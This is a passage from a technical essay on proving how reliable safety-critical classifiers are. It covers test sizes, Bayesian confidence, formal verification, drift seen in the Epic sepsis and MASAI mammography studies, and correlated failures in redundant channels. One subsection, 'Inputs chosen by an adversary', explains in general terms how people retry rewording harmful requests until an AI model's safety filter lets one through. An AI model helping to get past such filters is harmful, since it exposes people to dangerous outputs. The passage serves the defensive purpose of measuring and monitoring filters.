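Testing can readily support roles that allow one miss in ten or one in a hundred, such as an extra layer behind a barrier or a safety function at SIL 1. Testing the runway-sign detector is harder but may still be feasible. Supporting its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 requires a test on about 15,000 signs, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. Tests for SIL 3 and SIL 4 need thousands or tens of thousands of independent dangers, so they are realistic only where dangers are common or easy to stage.

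According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software of SIL 4 systems, but another part of the standard notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Starting from a prior belief

A claim with 95% confidence means that a detector whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. To calculate the chance that it does, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

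Littlewood and Strigini show how little a test adds if the assessor starts from ignorance. After a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so a failure-free run gives only an even chance of another run of the same length. Anyone who wants an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure has to observe 10⁹ hours first, or already have good reasons to expect such reliability.

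A full prior is hard to justify, because hardly anyone can say how likely each possible failure rate is. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements about the failure rate. The method then computes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give after the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends this method to binary classifiers.

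The simplest version works for misses per danger. The assessor states a confidence a that the miss rate is at most some target t, and wants to claim a weaker limit b. After n dangers without a miss, the lowest possible confidence in b is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The prior behind this formula gives probability to only two miss rates. All the probability that the detector is good goes to a miss rate of exactly t, where a run without misses is less likely than at any other good rate. The rest goes to a rate just above b, where such a run is more likely than at any other bad rate.

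Take a target of 0.1% and a limit of 1%. The number of dangers needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Dangers without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, so an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test. Someone has to justify the initial 90% or 95% confidence with evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in each of n projects. The chance that the next project succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. The earlier projects must also resemble the new one, and somebody must have shown that each of them met its target.

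### When the log leaves out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad apply the method to a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each decision is either correct, a false alarm (probability P), or a miss (probability Q). The claim is an upper limit on P + Q, the probability that a decision is wrong.

P and Q are both shares of all decisions, so P + Q doesn't measure how often the monitor misses a danger when one is present. A monitor that never intervened would have a P + Q equal to the prevalence of danger, which may be tiny. Salako and Muhammad write that their analysis can be extended to sensitivity and specificity, but their four theorems cover only the combined probability.

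The assessor in their example is 90% confident that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor also rules out a perfect monitor, either by stating that P + Q is above some very small floor or by making a stronger statement. The stronger statement is that P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵, so both types of error are possible.

As long as no failure occurs, the required number of correct decisions is the same for both statements, whether or not the log records the type of failure. By the formula, 95% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires about 840 million correct decisions.

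Suppose the monitor has made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that its error rate is below some limit, and then fails once. The table shows how many more correct decisions it needs to regain that confidence.

| Does the log record the failure's type? | Assessor's statement about imperfection | Further correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Either | About 10¹⁰ |
| Yes | P and Q each have a floor | About 10¹³ |
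| Yes | Only P + Q has a floor | No number is enough |

The last row follows because the weaker statement puts a floor only on the sum. This allows a prior under which a good monitor makes misses but never false alarms. Under that prior, a single false alarm rules out every good monitor. The assessor's confidence falls to zero, and later successes can't restore it because only bad monitors remain possible. The same happens after a miss, under a prior in which a good monitor makes only false alarms.

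If each error rate has its own floor, a false alarm from a good monitor is extremely unlikely but possible. A false alarm then sharply reduces the assessor's confidence in the monitor, but a long enough run of successes can restore it. The assessor can therefore regain confidence after a failure only if they accepted in advance that even a good monitor makes both types of error.

If the log records that a failure occurred but not its type, a good monitor could have produced the failure, and the calculation gives a much more favourable answer. That answer is not necessarily safe, because the method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the data and model used in the calculation. If the type were recorded, the same method could require a thousand times as many successes, or show that no number would be enough.

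Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest value. After two failures of unknown type, the assessor considers two false alarms, two misses, and one of each. The lowest confidence is zero if only the sum of P and Q has a lower bound. If P and Q each have a lower bound, the lowest confidence starts low and rises as the monitor makes more correct decisions.

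The zero result may seem unreasonable, since few engineers would expect a good monitor never to make one type of error. They can rule out that possibility by setting the separate floors above zero, but they need evidence for the values they choose. Salako and Muhammad cite tests in which the best pedestrian detectors of their time still made errors. These tests make a floor above zero plausible but don't show whether it should be 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹², so Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with different values.

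They also consider an assessor who doubts that decisions are independent, using a model in which the chance of an error depends on the result of the previous decision. As correct decisions accumulate in this model, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes can mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions, such as a quiet road, and the monitor may still fail often elsewhere.

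The correct label may also be impossible to observe. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume the reconstructed labels are correct. Their numbers are illustrative rather than derived from a vehicle's safety target. Their results also no longer apply after a significant software update.

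### What formal verification can add

Formal verification proves mathematically how a classifier behaves across a whole range of inputs. For example, a toy detector might take two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, calculate h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and label the image positive if h is at least 0.5. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, h is 1.0. If each brightness may change by up to 0.1, h can't fall below 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. This proves that the detector labels every image in that range positive, which testing images one at a time could not do.

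A real network contains many such steps. One way to verify it is to calculate a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. This is fast, but it ignores how the units vary together, so the ranges can become too wide to prove something that is true. An exact proof may have to check each combination of which units are at zero and which are above it. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out most of them in favourable cases, but the National Academies concluded in 2025 that formal proof does not scale to large networks.

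A proof covers only what engineers can define formally. They can define "the same image, with each pixel up to 2% brighter or darker", but not "every image that contains a person". Suppose a verifier proves, for each of 299 correctly labelled images of people, that no such change in brightness alters the label. This rules out those changes as a cause of misses near those images. But the test still contains only 299 independent dangerous cases, and the proof doesn't cover a person who looks different from all of them.

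Littlewood and Strigini, writing about conventional software, give two general reasons for caution about proofs. A proof may contain an error, and the formal description it relies on may not match the real product and its surroundings. For example, a proof about changes in brightness doesn't cover a cracked lens if the engineers left cracked lenses out of the description.

A proof can still support an assessor's prior confidence, for example by showing that small disturbances don't cause misses in the region it covers. Proofs are often more useful for the ordinary software around the classifier. Engineers may be able to prove that the program confirms a runway sign whenever at least 6 of 12 images are positive, or that a train brakes after every positive label. They still have to measure the classifier's miss rate by testing it on real dangers.

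## Do test results hold once the classifier is in use?

A test measures the miss rate under test conditions. Those conditions can change in service, and the operator may not notice because nobody is labelling the cases any more.

### Four ways conditions change

Failure probability, as Pai defines it, depends on how often each input occurs and which inputs the model gets wrong. Either can change after the test.

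| What changes | Example | Test evidence it invalidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mix of inputs | A detector tested mostly in clear weather meets a foggy winter | The overall miss rate, though separate rates for fog and clear weather still hold |
| Prevalence | A fence comes down and people cross the track ten times as often | Precision, calibration and any threshold that relies on calibrated scores, but not the miss rate |
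| The relation between input and danger | Doctors start ordering antibiotics as a precaution, so an order no longer points as strongly to a serious infection | Both error rates and the calibration |
| Someone chooses the inputs | A person rewords a harmful request until a filter lets it through | Every error rate measured on a fixed set of cases |

Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 2% of the people in the test were in fog, the overall miss rate was about 1.4%. In a winter when 30% of people are in fog, it rises to 6.7%. Testers who measured the two rates separately can calculate the new overall rate without another test.

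When prevalence changes, the odds formula can correct the scores and the miss rate stays the same, but the number of misses still grows in proportion to the number of dangers.

A change in the relation between inputs and danger is harder to notice than a change in the inputs themselves, because the inputs can look the same as before. A check that rejects unfamiliar inputs would not detect this change. An adversary can also make test results misleading by sending only an input that makes up one in a billion test cases.

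In practice, several things tend to change at once. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, in which a model for predicting sepsis did worse where sepsis was more common. Higher prevalence alone would not cause this, but those hospitals also had more patients with cancer or several illnesses at once, and sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people.

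### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection, organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gives every patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals began using it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the scores from 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. With an alert at a score of 6 or more:

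- The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.
- It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and about 12% of those patients had sepsis.
- Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have speeded up treatment for about 7% of sepsis patients.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The way Epic defined sepsis can explain most of that gap without any change in conditions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

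The Michigan team's second choice, to leave out scores that came after a clinician had acted, matters more for anyone designing a test. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score might rise fifteen minutes later. A test that counts this as a correct prediction gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. That is a fair description, but hospitals buy an early warning system to catch cases their doctors have not yet noticed, and a test using Epic's definition could not measure how well the model does this.

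A later analysis found that the sepsis model did no better than chance when it used only data recorded before patients had received tests or treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'*, 2024).

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in 2020. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so there were 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. The fall in patient numbers explains only part of the rise in share, because even if none of the missing patients would have caused alerts, the share would have risen only to about 14%. The University of Michigan paused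 its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra alerts were wrong. Even correct ones might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model built from decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

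*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had just installed and tuned the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so the study could compare the two on the same patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the new version without local tuning at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

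| Evaluation | Version | Area under the ROC curve | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (set by the testers) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the testers) | 13–26% |
| Tufts, per hospital stay | Second | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
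| Tufts, per prediction | Second | 0.62 | no figure | 4% |

The new model is clearly better, and it lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had acted. But the results still don't transfer between hospitals. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in one hospital system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss far more cases than it expected.

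The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. From the patient's point of view these cases are misses, and counting them that way lowers sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and to between 48% and 54% in the other three systems.

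The last two rows of the table describe the same model and the same patients. For the per-stay figure, Tuttle and colleagues judged a patient with sepsis by the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and a patient without sepsis by the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis usually left within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. For the per-prediction figure, they tested each hour whether the recent scores separated patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who wouldn't. Measured this way, which is much closer to what a nurse sees, the model gave 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated a common remedy, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell to 0.53 because early false alerts had silenced later true ones.

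Performance at the four health systems was also worse when measured per prediction, but the drop was much smaller, with areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.85 over a twelve-hour horizon. Local tuning may explain part of the difference.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, a classifier for breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara.

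*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists used the program Transpara in screening. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists turned these marks on after looking at the images without them. If the program wrongly gave an examination a low score, only one radiologist read it instead of two.

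| | With Transpara | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using Transpara found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about as many false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis for harm, which covered the first 80,033 women and showed that detection had not declined.

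The last row of the table shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The counts, 82 and 93, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The team had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if the trial could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The trial does not show that interval cancers became rarer. Interval cancers are so uncommon that even this result required about 100,000 women.

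### What interval cancers reveal

An ordinary accuracy study tests the classifier on old mammograms already labelled as cancerous or healthy. Most of the cancers were labelled because a radiologist saw them on the image. If everyone missed a tumour and nobody followed the woman up, her mammogram is labelled healthy, and a classifier that also misses the tumour is scored as correct.

Transpara recognises most cancers found at screening but only about half of interval cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If it recognised 95% of cancers found at screening, its sensitivity would be 95% on a test set containing only those cancers, but about 83% on a set that also included interval cancers in the proportion found in MASAI's standard group.

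Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points out that some interval cancers are new tumours that weren't there to be seen at screening, so not all of them are misses. Random assignment should make new tumours equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups' interval cancer rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with Transpara (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The totals include both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which turned up later. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from having 11 fewer interval cancers.

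Doctors also diagnosed 65 more cancers in total in the Transpara group, though the totals should be similar if the groups are alike. The most likely explanation is that the standard group contained about 65 cancers that neither screening nor symptoms had yet revealed (allowing for chance, between about 10 and 120). If these count as misses, the sensitivity of standard reading was closer to 62%. Some may grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those would bring no benefit. But most of the extra cancers found in the Transpara group were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is meant to find.

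MASAI is strong evidence for one arrangement, with one version of the program, one manufacturer's X-ray machines and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. It doesn't give a miss rate for Transpara working alone. The increase in detection, at least, has also been found outside Sweden. In a German study of 463,094 women, cited in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women.

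### Misses that nobody sees

Few operators can follow up 100,000 cases for two years. In most systems someone investigates the alarms and nobody looks at the rest.

In the base-rate example, the classifier caught 990 of the 1,000 dangers in a million cases. Staff who check every alarm but no other cases will record 990 dangers and no misses. If the classifier then deteriorates and catches only 500, they will still record no misses, and the track will seem to have become safer because they recorded fewer dangers.

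The sepsis studies have a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so their figures omit any sepsis case that both the doctors and the model missed.

The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the negatives, but the sample must be large. In the example, 10 of the 989,020 negative labels are misses, so a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. If it contains none, there could still be about 300 misses in total, and the sensitivity could be as low as 77%.

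Checking more of the cases that scored just below the threshold takes less work, as long as misses are concentrated there. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 1% of negatives with the highest scores. Staff would find those 8 by checking 9,890 cases. They should still sample some low-scoring cases, because otherwise they will never find misses that scored far below the threshold. They then have to weight the results. If they check one low-scoring case in 100, each miss they find there counts as about 100.

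Follow-up can reveal a classifier's misses when the danger eventually becomes apparent, as a tumour does, but it won't reveal that the classifier missed a person on the track who stepped off in time. Follow-up is also slow. The last women in the MASAI trial had their mammograms in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then, a hospital might well have installed a newer version of the program.

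### Shadow running and estimates for each situation

In shadow running, the classifier processes live cases and records its labels, but nobody acts on them. The people at risk keep whatever protection they had before. The sepsis model ran this way at Tufts, and clinicians never saw its scores.

Hiding the scores also keeps alerts from distorting the test results. A visible alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders may make a patient with failing organs meet the definition of sepsis. A false alarm is then recorded as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their four health systems. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, which is much easier before anyone relies on a classifier, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the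 effect was small.

Shadow running on a train with a driver would soon produce a lot of data from ordinary days and very little from bad ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep the ordinary days from hiding the bad ones. They divide the operational domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate count of detections and misses for each. If it isn't clear which situation applied, they split the observation. A miss that was 80% likely to have happened in rain adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The estimated detection rate for a situation is

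(detections + 1) / (detections + misses + 2)

so it starts at one half and moves as evidence comes in. An overall estimate then weights the situations by how often they occur.

They tried this on a current object detector and a public collection of labelled road images.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
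| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks extremely precise but is no guide to performance in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a lack of data, which would justify either more testing or keeping the vehicle out of such conditions. That seems too lenient. If the 22 people were independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear weather. But they may all come from a handful of images, and the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance alone.

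Splitting the evidence by situation means more data is needed. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, and showing a miss rate below 1% in every one would take 299 dangers per situation, or 4,485 altogether. Recording results under the wrong situation also distorts the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimated performance in fog improved, and a few wrong entries were enough because there was so little real fog data. The images in this experiment came with labels, but on the road, something other than the classifier has to establish that a person was there before anyone can count a miss.

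### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Companies that offer large AI models use classifiers to screen users' requests and detect harmful ones, such as a request for help making a weapon. Harmful requests are the positive class, so a miss lets one through to the model.

Suppose such a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test collection. Someone whose request is refused can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. People learn from refusals, which can raise their chance of success, and they tell each other what worked, so the same miss can happen thousands of times.

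The share of a fixed test list that the filter blocks is therefore a poor measure of protection. A more informative measure is how much time and effort skilled testers need to defeat the filter and obtain something harmful. Even that result reflects only what those testers knew at the time.

Operators have one advantage over a railway here, because failed attempts leave a record. When the filter refuses a run of requests from one account, operators have good reason to review the requests it allowed from that account. This is another way to sample negatives where misses are most likely.

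### When to withdraw or test again

Operators should decide in advance what will make them stop using a classifier, because once people depend on it, they will always have a reason to wait for more data. Operators can monitor some signals without knowing the correct labels.

The simplest measure to monitor is the share of cases labelled positive. In each of the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% or 10% of patients in the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had an alert. Two weeks after that case, the share reached 15%, which would have exceeded a limit of 12%. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A falling share deserves the same attention, since a classifier that starts to miss dangers labels fewer cases positive.

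Software can also compare incoming data with the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, do this for a simulated line of vehicles that read road signs. Their monitor measures how far each image is from the training images in red, green and blue. If the distance in any colour is so large that it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to simpler cruise control. Because the rule tests three colours, it could wrongly flag up to 3% of ordinary images, so a fleet operator would look for a lasting rise in the share of images flagged, not for single flags. The monitor can't detect a change in what the images mean.

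Known misses are the most serious signal. Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 1% and the detector misses three of the first 50 confirmed dangers. A detector with a 1% miss rate would miss three or more out of 50 only about 1.4% of the time. That result should be enough to take the detector out of service while someone investigates, and one unexplained miss should be enough if a single failure could kill many people.

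Other events call for a new test before anything has gone wrong:

- The operator wants to use the classifier in a place, or in weather, for which there are few or no results.
- Someone changes the camera, the threshold, the model or the way staff record the data it reads.
- An attacker gets past the classifier in a way that others could repeat.

If the results are bad only in fog, the operator can stop using the detector in fog instead of withdrawing it completely, as long as there is a reliable way to tell when it is foggy.

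Withdrawing a classifier also requires a working alternative. In MASAI, a software fault kept Transpara from analysing 342 examinations, which went through standard double reading because the radiologists were still available. If a screening programme had already cut its staff to match the lower workload, returning to double reading would require the remaining staff to do about 79% more readings.

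## Can a second channel or a human make up for the misses?

Double reading of mammograms relies on the second radiologist noticing tumours that the first one missed. Engineers use the same idea when they give a system two detectors, or a detector and a human. The benefit depends on the rule for combining their decisions and on how often both miss the same danger.

### Alarm if either fires, or only if both do

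Suppose each detector misses 1% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the detectors' errors are independent. The table shows the expected errors in a million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 10 | 9,990 |
| Alarm if either of two fires | 0.1 | 19,880 |
| Alarm only if both fire | 19.9 | 100 |
| Alarm if at least two of three fire | 0.3 | 298 |

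Under the "either" rule, the system misses a danger only if both detectors miss it, but it passes on the false alarms of both. The "both" rule reduces false alarms, but the system then misses any danger that either detector misses. This rule suits a defibrillator better than a train, because a wrong shock can do serious harm.

Swedish State Railways used the cautious rule for signals around Gothenburg. Two separately written programs calculated the settings, and the signals turned red whenever the results differed (Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

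A "both" rule can also be hidden in the logic that handles warnings. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's logic blocked its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended letting the device trigger the warning by itself.

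### What a small correlation does

If two channels each have a miss rate p, and their misses have a correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The next table uses a miss rate of 1% for each channel.

| Correlation | Both channels miss | Share of one channel's misses that the other also misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 danger in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
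| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | about 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

If two channels each miss one danger in 100, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes joint misses about 11 times as common as they would be if the channels were independent. This factor is larger for better channels. If each missed only one danger in 1,000, the same correlation would make joint misses about 100 times as common.

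Even so, the second channel is worth having. At a correlation of 0.1, the pair misses about 0.11% of dangers and has a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Lowering the threshold of the hypothetical detector in the earlier cost table gave a similar miss rate, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Correlation can arise without any connection between the channels. Suppose 10% of dangers occur in fog, and two cameras each miss 10% of those and nothing else. Each camera misses 1% overall. Within the fog their misses are independent, so both miss 1% of the foggy dangers, which is one danger in 1,000 overall. That is ten times the figure for independence, and the correlation is about 0.09. Littlewood and Rushby cite a general formula for this effect:

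probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of difficulty

The last term measures the extent to which situations that are difficult for channel A are also difficult for channel B. In the fog example, it is 0.0009.

The term can be negative, which is the best argument for using different kinds of sensor. If the second channel is a radar that works well in fog but misses people beside metal fences, it might never miss the same person as the first channel. But a small or half-hidden person may be hard for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner (lidar) to detect, so developers have to test the sensors together on the same dangers.

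To show with 95% confidence that the second channel catches at least 90% of the first channel's misses, testers need to collect 29 such misses, and the second channel must catch them all. If the first channel misses 1% of dangerous cases, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 dangerous cases. Testing the pair directly against a limit of one miss in 1,000 would take only slightly more.

Misses shared by all channels could put the freight-train detector from Gleirscher and colleagues well over its limit of 1.2 missed obstacles per million. In theory, its six channels meet that limit easily. But if all six missed the same one obstacle in every 100,000, the detector would miss at least ten per million, however well the channels performed otherwise.

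### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data, and its final output was a yes-or-no label for whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

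Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases more than one program failed, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed every one of those times too. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have failed as often as version 8 alone. Other pairs never failed together. An average over many pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how often the two versions an engineer wants to install will fail together.

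Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson point out that other applications might give different results. They concluded only that a combination of versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described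 it inaccurately.

Testing can't show that versions fail independently when the target failure rate is extremely low, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The question is topical again because language models make it inexpensive to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model could easily share more misunderstandings than those written by students at two universities did.

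### Shared errors among neural networks

Neural networks that learn the same task from the same examples may well make the same mistakes. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured how much the networks' mistakes overlapped on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They used a convolutional design, which looks for local patterns in an image, and a simpler fully connected design. Networks of the same design differed only in the precision of their calculations.

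| Pair | Wrong individually | Both give the same wrong digit | Both wrong, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% |
| Two fully connected networks | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% |
| One of each | 0.42% and 1.60% | 0.19% | 0.007% |

The two convolutional networks shared about 100 times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. In the earlier formula, the correlations are at least 0.46, 0.72 and 0.23. Mixing the designs reduced the overlap, but the fully connected network still repeated 45% of the convolutional network's errors.

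Doran and Reif also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training images and added their scores. The combination was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. Splitting the data made the networks less alike but also made each one less accurate.

These were small networks on an easy ten-class task, so the numbers don't carry over to detecting people on a track. But the networks likely failed together because a badly written digit is hard for all of them, and a person in fog is likewise hard for every camera. Anyone proposing two learned channels for a safety function should expect a correlation well above 0.1 and then measure it.

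### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. It works when one channel is simple enough that it may have no design faults.

Their model was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that they were faultless. This channel was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

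Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby define B as perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be safe, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever demand arrives. A's failure on one particular demand therefore tells us nothing about whether B is perfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

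The third step would be wrong for two ordinary channels. When A fails, the demand is more likely to be a difficult one, so B is more likely to fail on it too.

The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked. Both could follow from the same mistaken requirement, for instance. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance, C, for causes common to both channels:

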